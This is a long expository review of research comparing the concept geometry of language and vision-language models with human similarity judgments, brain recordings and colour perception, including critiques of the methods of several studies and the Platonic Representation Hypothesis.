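*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 open models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third, with all three drawn from a set of 128 THINGS objects. The researchers turned each model's answers into a map with 30 dimensions, rotated, shifted and scaled it to fit the human map as closely as possible, and measured the fit with R².

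Large models also tend to be newer and trained on more data, so the study estimated each property's effect both alone and with the others held constant.

| Property of the model | Alone | Change in R² with the others held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Higher R² (t = 5.11) | +0.13 |
| Width of the feed-forward layers | r = 0.40 | +0.049 |
| Length of the internal vectors | r = 0.54 | +0.048 |
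| Longest text it can process | r = 0.35 | +0.042 |
| Number of attention heads | r = 0.52 | −0.045 |
| Number of parameters | r = 0.45 | No reliable effect |
| Amount of training text | r = 0.33 | No reliable effect |
| Training on images | No reliable effect | −0.10 |

Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, had the largest effect. It was also the strongest predictor when the researchers repeated the study with 213 words for emotions. The negative effect of training on images is much less certain, because it barely reached statistical significance and few of the models had such training.

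An instruction-tuned model might score higher just because it is better at answering questions. A model that often fails to answer the question makes noisy choices, which produce a poor map whatever its concepts are like. The representations in *Cat, Rat, Meow* avoid this problem because they don't depend on the model's answers. Instruction tuning raised the agreement of Qwen 2.5's representations with people from about 0.67 to about 0.79, but Llama 3.1's only from 0.81 to 0.82, and OpenELM's not at all. So instruction tuning does change the internal geometry of some models, though probably by less than the difference in answers suggests.

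Studdiford and colleagues also tracked a few model families across the stages of this later training. Human-likeness rose when developers trained the models on example answers and on preferences between answers. It changed little when they rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to math problems. Example answers and preferences carry more information about what people would say.

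Among the most capable models, general ability was a poor predictor of how human-like a model's map was. OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.4 scored 90.9 on a demanding reasoning benchmark, yet several open models with far lower scores had more human-like maps. FastText also did notably well, which seems to conflict with its weak performance on individual THINGS choices. This may be because R² for a whole map depends mostly on the large distances between broad groups, so a map that separates animals from furniture can score well even if it gets many finer choices wrong.

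### Does the arrangement change with the question?

All these comparisons assume that a model has a single arrangement of objects. Suresh and colleagues questioned this in 2023, when they found that people's maps of 30 tools and reptiles stayed similar across three tasks while GPT-3's did not. GPT-3's direct ratings did worst, capturing 32 per cent of the variation in distances based on people's feature lists and 14 per cent of the variation in those based on their word choices. The ratings of FLAN-T5 XXL, a smaller open model, did not properly separate the tools from the reptiles.

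Suresh's group offered the explanation that people seem to use a common store of knowledge about each concept in every task, while a language model computes a word's vector from the surrounding text. New instructions can therefore change the vector and with it the geometry. Asking models to reason step by step brought their geometry closer to people's, but made only some models more consistent across tasks. Noise is another possible cause, because the human ratings were averages over ten people, while GPT-3 appears to have rated each pair only once.

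Evidence from newer models is mixed. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, the smallest models' answers agreed with people far less than their representations did, but this gap had closed in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.82 for both its answers and its representations. Equal scores can come from different choices, though, and Du's group found a correlation of only 0.55 between the geometries of that model's answers and representations. The eight small models Schiekiera tested in 2026 also gave different geometries in different tasks.

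When Llama 3 70B worked from definitions, its similarity matrix after 24 examples correlated at 0.97 with its matrix after 120. Every prompt posed the same task in the same format, so this shows that the matrix remained stable with more examples, but not whether it would be stable across tasks.

None of these studies gave a model all three of Suresh's tasks. Studdiford's *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025), which shares three authors with Suresh's study, used only one of the tasks but still cited Suresh's 2023 result as evidence that a model's results vary with the task. Repeating all three tasks on a leading 2026 model would be inexpensive, since 30 objects need only 435 ratings, 3,600 word choices and about 17,000 yes-or-no questions about features.

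### Robins, penguins and compression

People also regard some members of a category as more typical than others, such as a robin rather than a penguin for birds. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether more than 40 language models share this structure, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic 1970s experiments. They sorted each model's vectors into groups with k-means, an algorithm that looks for compact clusters. The groups overlapped well with human categories, typically scoring 0.55 at the best layer, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, and fixed word vectors did about as well as many recent models.

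The models did much worse on typicality. Shani's group measured the similarity between an item's vector and the vector for its category name, then correlated it with human typicality ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most of the models that generate text. These figures come from the input layer, before a model has processed the word in context. Correlations were even lower in the layers that separated the categories best, so the choice of layer doesn't seem to explain the weak results.

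The paper also argues that models compress concepts more aggressively than people and lose meaning as a result. It scores any division of *N* items into groups by

$$\mathcal{L}=\Big(\log_2 N-\frac{1}{N}\sum_c n_c\log_2 n_c\Big)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i\in c}\lVert e_i-\bar e_c\rVert^2$$

where *n* is the number of items in a group, *e* is an item's vector, and *ē* is the average vector of its group. The first part is the number of bits that the group reveals about which item it is. The second is how spread out the groups are. Lower scores mean more efficient grouping, and the models' groups scored lower than human categories throughout.

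An invented example shows why this is weak evidence. Suppose a model places four animals on a line mostly by whether they fly, with the robin at 0, the bat at 1, the penguin at 4 and the mouse at 5. K-means pairs the robin with the bat and the penguin with the mouse. The first part of the score is 1 bit and the spread is 0.25, for a total of 1.25. People pair the two birds and the two mammals, which gives the same 1 bit but a spread of 4, for a total of 5. The model's groups look four times as efficient because k-means minimizes spread in the model's own space.

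Human categories have no vectors, so their spread must also be measured with a model's vectors. K-means chooses groups to minimize that spread, so with the same number of groups, its clusters will nearly always be tighter than the human categories, whatever the model has learned. A fairer comparison would measure both groupings in a space based on neither the model's vectors nor the human categories.

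The typicality result does not have this problem, and it covers open models up to early 2025. Shani and colleagues needed access to internal vectors, which ruled out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. Even for open models, the result may reflect the measure more than missing knowledge. Llama 3 could rank animals by speed very well, so models may also encode how birdlike a robin is in a way that similarity to the word "bird" does not capture. Asking a leading model for typicality ratings directly would be a simple check.

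### Comparisons with brain recordings

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares 36 language models and 594 vision models with brain scans of four people looking at thousands of photographs. The vision models received the photographs, and the language models received captions. Models with better benchmark scores had similarity matrices closer to those of the brain, with a correlation across models of 0.89 for language and 0.53 for vision. These correlations measure how closely brain similarity tracks performance, not how similar any model is to a brain. In the language models followed through training, brain similarity levelled off after about a tenth of the training text, while performance continued to improve. The 2025 version suggested that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards ability. The version for the machine-learning conference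 ICML 2026 calls them "a robust early-emerging correlate of learning", which fits the evidence better.

The people in the scanner were looking at pictures, not reading, so the results provide little evidence about whether language models process language as the brain does. The captions also came from people, who had already picked out what mattered in each scene. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (Simkova, Doerig and colleagues, 2025), 63 participants arranged 100 photographs by similarity and, separately, the 100 captions. The two average arrangements correlated at 0.78, and they predicted other people's brain responses to the photographs about equally well, with peak correlations of 0.36 and 0.35. Any model that captures which captions are alike should therefore match the brain's visual responses to some extent. The match is weakest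 where colour and texture matter. In the study that used definitions, vectors fitted to human choices explained more activity in early visual areas than Llama 3's vectors did.

### Training models on human judgments

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) used odd-one-out choices to test whether image models that classify better also have more human-like concepts. If they did, models wouldn't need to be taught the human arrangement. According to Studdiford's summary, the training data and training goal strongly affected how human-like the concepts were, while model size and design had hardly any effect.

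Lukas Muttenthaler, who led that study, and others have since tried to train vision models to arrange objects the way people do. They first needed human judgments about more than broad categories. For *Evaluating and supervising vision models with multi-level similarity judgments* (2024), Muttenthaler, Born and colleagues collected odd-one-out choices at three levels: coarse distinctions between kinds of thing, finer distinctions, and the boundaries between classes.

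There are too few human choices to retrain a large model on them directly, so *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) uses them to build a teacher model that can label more images. The researchers start with a large vision model and fit it to a small set of human choices by replacing each of its vectors *x* with *Wx* + *b*. The matrix *W* can stretch directions that matter to people, perhaps the one that separates animals from objects, and shrink others. The adjusted model then labels as many new sets of images as the researchers want, and they train other vision models to reproduce its similarities. These models matched human judgments better on several psychological tasks, and also became more accurate and more robust to unfamiliar images on many ordinary vision tasks.

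The first step matters most for the question of convergence because a linear adjustment cannot add information that the original vectors lack. The teacher must already have contained much of the information people use, but with the wrong weight. The vision models of those years had therefore learned many of the right distinctions without arranging them as people do. The gains on ordinary tasks also suggest that the human arrangement is useful, so it is surprising that standard training did not produce it.

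Instruction tuning involves much less training than the original training on text, but it brought some language models' groupings closer to people's. It probably changed how the models weighted and used what they had already learned, as fine-tuning on word ratings seems to have done in Wu's experiment.

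## Does training on images make a model's concepts more human-like?

When GPT-3.5 grouped everyday objects, its choices showed no dimensions for particular colours or shapes. Training on images seems an obvious way to supply them. Researchers have often tested this idea by comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, which OpenAI also trained on images, but two such comparisons give conflicting evidence. In Marjieh's study of the senses, GPT-4's correlation with people's judgments was 0.15 higher than that of earlier models for colour, but it was also 0.16 higher for pitch, which a model is unlikely to learn from images. In Xu's study of word ratings, GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 tended to be larger on more visual scales, with a correlation of 0.77 across the 18 scales.

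Neither result isolates the effect of images, because GPT-4 was also larger and trained on more data. Marjieh's models received colours as hex codes, so training on images could have added little. In Xu's study, GPT-3.5's ratings of pleasantness, which has little to do with sight, were already close to people's, so GPT-4 had little room to improve on them. The text-only DeepSeek-V3 also later matched GPT-4.

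GPT-3.5's results also understate how much a model can learn from text. *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Ogg, Bose and colleagues, 2024) had models rate the relatedness of every pair among 67 words for common things, and compared their ratings with those of eight people. GPT-3.5's ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with the human average, and GPT-4o's had 0.74. GloVe's fixed word vectors, which are learned from text alone, scored 0.64, so a method that uses no images can close most of the gap between the two models. A version of GPT-4 labelled text-only scored 0.70, but the label may mean only that this version doesn't accept images as input, and its training may still have included them.

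### The same language model with and without vision

Most vision-language models start out as text-only models. A developer attaches a vision encoder, which turns pictures into vectors, to a finished language model and trains the combination on pictures and text. The original and resulting models form a matched pair, so if both receive only text, any difference between them should come from the additional training.

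Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, tested seven matched pairs of models on categories such as dog, canine, mammal and animal. They turned the annotations of 1,342 photographs into written descriptions and asked the models yes-or-no questions about the descriptions. They replaced a word in each question with a broader term, so a model had to connect, for example, "mammal" in the question with "dog" in the description. A model got credit only if it also answered correctly when each of four unrelated words was used instead.

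The vision-language model did better in six of the seven pairs, although it received only descriptions of the photographs. The photographs came from a public question-answering dataset, so the models might have been trained on the answers. Qin's group checked this by removing the descriptions, and most models then did little better than chance.

Vision training hardly changed the category information in the models. When asked directly whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. Qin and colleagues also took the vectors from which each model chooses its next word, applied a transformation that brings out the hierarchy of categories, and compared the results using RSA. The similarity matrices of the two models in a pair correlated at 0.95 to 0.99. Their agreement with WordNet, a database that arranges English words by category, differed by at most 0.01. For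 Qwen2.5, one of the pairs in which vision training helped most with the questions, agreement was 0.39 before vision training and 0.38 after.

Qin's group concludes that training on images and text helps a model use its knowledge of categories without changing that knowledge much. This improvement may come from practice at answering questions rather than from the images. Developers often finish a vision-language model by training it to answer questions about pictures, which may also help it answer questions about a described scene. However, the vision-language models did especially well when the narrower and the broader category look alike, a preliminary result that suggests the images do help.

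### The Llama pairs and concrete words

A word is concrete if people can experience what it refers to directly, as with "apple" but not "justice". If pictures improve a model's concepts, they should help most with concrete words. In *Grounded Concreteness*, Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026) tested this on two matched pairs of Meta models, each made up of a text-only Llama 3.1 model and a Llama 3.2 Vision model. They gave the models about 12,000 questions from seven benchmarks and measured each question's concreteness by averaging human ratings of its words. They also measured how tightly words of similar concreteness cluster inside each model, and compared concreteness ratings given by the larger pair with those given by people.

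| | 8B text-only | 11B vision | 70B text-only | 90B vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68.0% | 77.5% | 78.8% | 85.5% |
| Correct answers without the PIQA benchmark | 71.0% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 86.5% |
| Spread of the most concrete words | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Spread of the most abstract words | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Mismatch with human concreteness ratings | – | – | 10.1 | 9.4 |

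The vision models gave more correct answers than the text-only models at every level of concreteness, and their lead was largest on the most concrete questions. But one benchmark, PIQA, distorts the comparison. In each PIQA question, the model chooses which of two ways of doing something with physical objects would work, so guessing would get 50 per cent right. The 8B text-only model scored 35 per cent, probably because it often failed to answer in the required form. PIQA supplied 8 per cent of the questions but 31 per cent of the smaller vision model's extra correct answers. Its questions are probably among the more concrete ones, and if so, they also partly explain why the lead grows with concreteness.

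The vision models' clusters were tighter for concrete words, but the improvement was slightly larger for the most abstract words, so the clustering result isn't specific to concrete words. Roy's group measured the spread on a two-dimensional map made with t-SNE, which keeps neighbours together but distorts larger distances. The ratings are also hard to interpret because the prompt asked for ratings from 1 to 7, while the human ratings stop at 5. Unless the researchers rescaled them, a model's 6 or 7 could not match any human answer.

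It is also unclear how adding vision could have changed Llama's answers to text. Llama 3.2 Vision combines the Llama 3.1 language model with a vision encoder and adapter layers that feed image information into the language model. Qin and colleagues cite Meta's report on Llama 3 for the argument that developers should keep the language model's weights fixed while training the rest. If Meta did this for Llama 3.2 Vision, the two models should process text identically when there is no picture, because they have the same language weights and the adapter has nothing to pass on.

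The 8B text-only model and its vision counterpart already differ in the second layer. Roy's group correlated each word's concreteness with how widely the model spreads its attention over other words, and in that layer the correlation was −0.32 for the text-only model and −0.28 for the vision model. Identical weights and input would give identical numbers, so either the weights changed or something else differed between the two runs, such as the software, prompt formatting or model versions. The two base Llama models were also the only pair in Qin's study that clearly differed on direct questions about categories, so a mistake by one research group would not fully explain the differences.

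Both sets of weights are public, so anyone could check whether the language weights are the same by subtracting one set from the other. If they are, the Llama results provide no evidence about what models learn from pictures.

### Eye movements and brain scans during reading

*Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared only base models, which had no instruction tuning, with recordings of 52 native English speakers who read 148 sentences from science articles in a brain scanner. This avoided both the question-answering format and the extra practice in answering questions. An eye tracker recorded when the readers looked back at an earlier word, which people often do to resolve an ambiguity or to connect a word with what came before.

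A language model's attention also links each word to earlier ones. Wu's group used the strength of these links to predict how often readers looked back from one word to another and how active each part of the cortex was when they did. They fitted the predictions on four articles and tested them on the fifth. As a check, they repeated the analysis with the models' internal vectors. The eye-movement figures below come from that repeat.

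| | Qwen2 and Qwen2-VL | DeepSeek and DeepSeek-VL | Mistral and Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two models' similarity matrices | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Gain in predicting looks back (R²) | +0.0016 | +0.0033 | +0.0010 (not significant) |
| Gain in matching activity across the cortex | −0.0006 | +0.0005 | +0.0014 |
| Same, least visual fifth of sentences | −0.0014 | −0.0025 | +0.0015 |
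| Same, most visual fifth of sentences | +0.0030 | +0.0022 | +0.0014 |

Each gain is the vision-language model's score minus the text-only model's. The last three rows show differences in correlation after a standard transformation. Two vision-language models were slightly but reliably better than their text-only counterparts at predicting looks back. Wu and colleagues found all three pairs equivalent over the whole cortex, meaning any difference was smaller than 0.01.

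For Qwen2 and DeepSeek, the vision-language model's advantage grew with how strongly the words in a sentence evoke sight. It matched brain activity slightly worse on the least visual sentences and slightly better on the most visual ones. This is what we would expect if Xu's result reflected vision, but the effect is tiny. Differences in how visual the sentences were accounted for only 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in the advantage. A smaller Qwen2 pair showed the same trend, but it was not significant.

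Idefics2 showed neither effect. Its developers adjusted Mistral's weights only through small added matrices, whereas the developers of the other two models retrained the whole language model. Idefics2 therefore stayed closer to its parent than the other two did, as the first row of the table shows. It makes sense that a language model has to change before its response to text can, which is another reason to be wary of the Llama results if Meta froze the weights.

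But Qwen2-VL's retraining added text as well as pictures, about 1.4 trillion further tokens in total. Much of the text that accompanies pictures describes what they show, so a model trained on the captions alone might also improve on visual sentences. Wu's group notes that its comparison can't separate the effect of pictures from that of more text.

Evidence from brain responses to single concepts is similarly mixed. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2024) used scans of 16 people thinking about 180 concepts, which they saw as words either in sentences or next to pictures. Idefics2 and LLaVA-NeXT, which is also built on a text-only model, matched the scans better than their text-only counterparts when they received the pictures, but not when they received the sentences. When the models received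 only the words, Idefics2 still matched the scans of people who had seen pictures better than Mistral did, but LLaVA-NeXT matched them less well than the text-only Llama 3 in the brain's visual regions.

VisualBERT, an older model that started from BERT's weights and was also trained on images, matched the brain scans better than BERT even when given sentences without pictures, though its correlation was only about 0.1. The extra training didn't reliably improve the match in newer models that generate text.

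### Words compared with pictures

The effects of training on images might appear only when a model is given an image. Ogg and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rate 55 common things twice, once as words and once as photographs. They compared both sets of ratings with distances based on people's odd-one-out choices about the THINGS photographs.

| What the model or person rated | Correlation with people's choices about photographs |
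|---|---|
| People, words | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o, words | 0.69 |
| GloVe, words | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o, its own descriptions of the photographs | 0.61 to 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, photographs | 0.55 to 0.61 |

The ranges cover two sets of photographs, one with plain grey backgrounds and one with natural ones. GPT-4o agreed with people slightly less when it received pictures than when it received words, even though the people had looked at pictures. The difference shrank when it described each picture first and then rated the descriptions. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-Vision also improved with descriptions.

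One explanation is that a photograph shows a particular angle, background and lighting, which people seem to disregard when they judge how similar two objects are. A word refers only to a kind of thing, and a description leaves out most of these details. Training on images may still have helped GPT-4o by improving its ratings of words, but there is little sign of this here, since GloVe did almost as well on words.

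Words like "dog" and "chair" capture most of what people use to tell common objects apart, but rocks are harder to distinguish in words. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had models rate the visual similarity of all 64,620 pairs among 360 photographs of rocks. They turned each model's ratings into an eight-dimensional map, then rotated and scaled it to fit human data on the same rocks.

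GPT-4o's map correlated with the human data at 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size. Correlations for hue from red to green varied much more between models, from almost zero for an image classifier trained without language to 0.32 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. GPT-4o's score rose to 0.80 when its map had ten dimensions instead of eight, so its ratings did reflect hue, but too weakly for the smaller map to preserve it.

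GPT-4o's map was also better than a map made from human similarity ratings at predicting how people sorted rocks into geological categories. Most pairs had only one or two human ratings, so the human map was very noisy, and the result doesn't mean that the model understood the rocks better than people do. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models capture a less noisy version of human perception.

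### Colour in vision-language models

Training on images should help most with colour, because colour words are few and text-only models arrange them only roughly as people do. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested three open models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3, on images of shapes in 100 hues. The hues were evenly spaced around the colour wheel of HSV, which describes a colour by its hue, saturation and brightness. For each hue, they averaged the vectors that the vision encoder passes to the language model.

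The hues formed a closed loop in all three models, but the loop was uneven, with the shades that English speakers call green bunched together. The arrangement was nearly the same across models, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 between their similarity matrices. The models also seemed to use it. When the researchers replaced one colour's direction with another's, the models reported the new colour in 85 to 96 per cent of trials with ordinary photographs. The arrangement also predicted the models' confidence when choosing the closest match to a colour better than distance on the HSV wheel did, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84 compared with 0.60 to 0.66.

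Savietto and colleagues describe the loop as bent toward the categories of language, but leave open whether the language model causes the bending. A simpler explanation is that the HSV wheel is itself uneven. It rearranges RGB values, and equal steps around it don't look equally different. People, too, see a long stretch of it as much the same green. Comparing the models with human similarity judgments, or with CIELAB, would show how much of the bunching matches human perception.

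Human-like colour categories may not need words. *Beyond Color Geometry* compared eleven image encoders with a model of colour naming fitted to a survey of 2,496 people. Encoders trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, with no text, agreed best with the human categories, scoring 0.67. Encoders trained to match pictures with text scored between 0.44 and 0.56. The gap remained after the researchers removed the effect of ordinary colour distance. The encoders also differed in their training data, so the training task may not be the cause of the gap. Which encoders seem most human-like also depends on the human data used. In a comparison of sixteen networks cited in the paper, CLIP, an encoder trained on pictures and captions, came closest to people's judgments of colour similarity.

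The full models use coarser colour names than the many terms people have produced. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) showed 957 colours to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and asked them to name each one 100 times. 21 terms, such as "green", "teal" and "lavender", accounted for 67.7 per cent of all answers. Models that went beyond these terms mostly added words like "light" and "dark" rather than using distinct names such as "crimson". When limited to single words, the models agreed with people on 83 to 100 per cent of 111 typical colours. On a fuller set of 330, they agreed with two computer models of human colour naming on only 64 to 83 per cent.

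The comparison exaggerates the difference in vocabulary. The 957 colours came from a large online survey, and the human terms combine the answers of many people, none of whom would use all the names. The prompt also asked the models for a simple name in everyday language. Gomez-Villa and colleagues would need to give people the same colours and instructions to show how much finer human naming is. They did find that naming depends on more than vision, because the choice of colour terms changed with the language model across four sizes of InternVL that share a vision encoder.

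### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

Pictures help most with visible properties that words seldom distinguish, such as the grain and shine of a rock. The clear evidence for this comes from models that are given the picture. When matched pairs of models receive only text, image training raises correlations on visual sentences by a few thousandths and barely changes how categories are arranged. The much larger gains in answering questions may come from practice with questions or, in Llama's case, from a flaw in the comparison.

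None of the matched-pair studies measured distances among colour words, where a benefit from training on images should be easiest to find. A first test would be easy to run, because Loyola's group has measured how closely Qwen2.5's arrangement of colour descriptions matches the CIELAB colour space. Researchers could repeat this on Qwen2.5-VL with the same descriptions and no pictures.

That test would still mix the effects of the pictures and the additional text. To separate the two, researchers would have to train the models themselves, as Wu and colleagues also recommend. They could take three copies of one language model and continue training each on the same captions for the same number of steps, with no weights frozen. One copy would receive each caption with its picture, another the captions alone, and the third the captions with pictures that belong to other captions. The third copy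 would show whether the added components and the presence of images make a difference even when the pictures don't match the captions.

All three models would then judge colours, shapes and textures from words alone. They would also judge pitch, as Marjieh's models did, because pictures should not improve those judgements. If only the copy with the right pictures became more human-like in its colour judgements, and its pitch judgements did not improve, the pictures would be the only remaining explanation. If the copy trained on captions alone improved just as much on colour, the benefit would come from what people write about pictures.

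## Do text models and image models arrange the world alike as they improve?

Adding pictures to a language model's training hardly changed how it arranged words, but language models and image models trained separately might still reach the same arrangement. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes converge on one statistical model of reality as they improve. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. In the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and a good enough learner could use either to work out what the world that produced them is like.

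Huh's group first compared 78 image models. Those that did well on more of 19 image-classification tasks also arranged 1,000 photographs of places more like one another. The group then gave image models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, gave language models the captions, and measured the extent to which each pair of models placed the same items close together.

### Counting shared neighbours

They used the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each item *i*, let *Sᵢ* be the *k* items whose pictures the image model places closest to picture *i*, and let *Tᵢ* be the *k* items whose captions the language model places closest to caption *i*. With *n* items, the score is

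$$m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_i\cap T_i|}{k}$$

An invented case with five items and *k* = 2 shows how it works.

| Item | Two nearest pictures | Two nearest captions | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | Surfer, dog on a sofa | Dog on a sofa, cat on a sofa | 1 |
| Dog on a sofa | Cat on a sofa, dog on a beach | Dog on a beach, cat on a sofa | 2 |
| Cat on a sofa | Dog on a sofa, dog on a beach | Dog on a sofa, dog on a beach | 2 |
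| Surfer on a beach | Dog on a beach, bus | Dog on a beach, dog on a sofa | 1 |
| Bus in a street | Surfer, dog on a beach | Surfer, cat on a sofa | 1 |

The models share 7 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.7. This is only 0.2 above chance, because two unrelated models would share *k*/(*n* − 1) of their neighbours on average, which is 0.5 here (*n* is the number of items and *k* the number of neighbours per item). With 1,024 items and ten neighbours per item, chance is just under 0.01.

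Huh's group used ten neighbours, scored every pairing of a layer in one model with a layer in the other, and kept the highest score. Language models that predicted text better scored higher with the image models, and the relationship was roughly linear. The highest score was 0.16, so the two models shared, on average, fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours. The group left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

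Their early attempts with CKA had shown only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They argued that CKA is too strict for this purpose because it counts every comparison, including how similar an orange is to Bill Gates.

### Why pictures and sentences might lead to the same arrangement

Huh and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Imagine a world made of separate events, each of which leaves exactly one picture and one sentence. A learner receives two observations and has to tell whether they occurred close together in time or came from random moments. It does this by giving each observation a vector *f*, and with ideal training the product of two vectors becomes

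$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c$$

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is how often the two occur together and *c* is a constant. The fraction compares this with chance, much as the association score for months does in Karkada's theory. Since every event has one picture and one sentence, the fraction is the same for two events, for their pictures and for their sentences. A learner that receives only pictures and one that receives only sentences must therefore end up with the same similarity matrix.

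The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | How well it holds |
|---|---|
| The world consists of a finite number of separate events | A simplification, which Huh and colleagues acknowledge |
| Each event matches exactly one picture and one sentence | Many captions fit one photograph, and many photographs fit one caption |
| Pictures and sentences cover the same events equally often | Photographers and writers choose different things to record |
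| The learner separates pairs that occur together from random pairs | True of some image models, but language models predict the next token |
| Some set of vectors can reproduce the logarithms exactly | Proved only if co-occurrence is smooth enough, a condition the researchers call somewhat strict |
| Training reaches the best possible solution | Real models can only approach it |

Text and image models can differ simply because writers leave things out. Suppose waves appear in 10 per cent of scenes, sand in 10 per cent, and both in 4 per cent. They occur together four times as often as they would by chance, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 1.39. Suppose also that writers describing scenes with both leave out the sand half the time. In the text, sand then appears in 8 per cent of scenes and both appear in 2 per cent. The ratio falls to 2.5 and its logarithm to 0.92, so even ideal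 learners would differ in how closely they associate waves with sand.

Huh and colleagues recognise that pictures and text may not be able to convey all the same information. No photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and they doubt that words can convey a total solar eclipse. They suggest that the amount of information pictures and text share limits how closely the models can agree. In a preliminary test, language models agreed better with image models when the captions were more detailed.

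The argument describes where learning would end, but not why better models should come closer to that point. Huh's group proposes three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to be able to form the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

The researchers tested the idea on colour. They counted which pixel colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs and turned the counts into a map. They made two more maps from language models' vectors for 20 colour words. All three maps looked roughly like the CIELAB colour space, but the researchers show this only in pictures and give no score for the similarity. The pixel map's resemblance is also less surprising because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface and so have similar colours.

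### From a thousand pairs to 15 million

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the neighbour test on much larger collections. It compared OpenLLaMA, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, with DINOv2, an image model trained without text. The test still started from the 1,024 Wikipedia items, but their neighbours could now come from up to 15 million pairs from the web. The score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one.

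A larger collection makes the test finer. Ten items out of 1,024 are the nearest 1 per cent, but ten out of 15 million are the nearest 0.00007 per cent. A small collection may contain only a few other animals or beaches, so a dog on a beach can have the same nearest neighbour in two models because nothing closer is available. Suppose the invented collection gains a cat on the same beach and a dog in a park. In the image model, the dog on the beach might now be nearest to the cat and the surfer, while in the text model its caption might be nearest to those for the dog in the park and the dog on the sofa. The two models shared one neighbour for this item before and now share none, although neither model has changed.

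When Koepke's group defined each item's neighbourhood as the nearest 1 per cent of the collection, the score changed little as the collection grew. The two models therefore arrange broad categories similarly but seldom match on finer comparisons, such as which dogs are most alike.

A finer test could lower the score between any two models, so the researchers also compared models of the same kind. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA chose the same nearest caption about 60 per cent of the time, however large the collection. Scores between image models, including two with different training methods, at most halved, while the score between text and images fell about fiftyfold. Koepke's group also had Google's Gemini describe a million of the pictures in about 500 words each. These descriptions raised the scores, but the scores still fell as the collection grew, so poor captions don't explain the fall.

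A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, but it means the two models share less than 1 per cent of their neighbours. Models with identical geometry would share all of them, whatever the size of the collection.

Text and image models do agree at a coarse level. OpenLLaMA was trained only on text and DINOv2 only on images, yet they sort much of the world into similar kinds. Koepke and colleagues say this is to be expected from overlapping internet data.

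They examined the remaining differences using photographs from ImageNet, which sorts images into 1,000 classes such as dog breeds and vehicles. They compared DINOv2 with 12 language models that received detailed descriptions of the photographs. The table shows how close text-image agreement came to the agreement between image models.

| Measure | Share of the agreement between image models |
|---|---|
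| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA over all photographs | 51–58% |
| RSA within each class | 77–85% |
| RSA between class averages | about 84% |

The last figure compares a correlation of 0.79 with one of 0.94, the lowest between two image models. CKA is high because it depends mostly on a few broad distinctions. When the researchers kept only the three strongest directions in DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, RSA was 0.75. It fell to 0.55 when they added the remaining directions, although these carried real structure within each model.

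Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share coarse categories but organise the fine detail within them differently. The RSA results only partly support this. As a share of the agreement among image models, agreement between image and language models is about as high within classes as between class averages, though the within-class share may be inflated if image models also agree less with each other within a class. The share is lowest for all photographs together, where most pairs come from different classes. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about faint similarities between unrelated things, such as whether a teapot is more like a lizard or a bus, which Huh's group wanted to ignore.

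### Does the trend continue in stronger models?

The hypothesis predicts that agreement will keep rising as models improve. Koepke's group tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs to see whether the line fitted to Huh's models predicted the scores of newer, stronger ones. When the researchers measured ability with four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line predicted those scores less accurately than the newer models' average did (R² between −1.75 and −0.58), and the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 had levelled off. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction or commonsense sentence completion, as Huh's group had (R² of 0.49 and 0.30).

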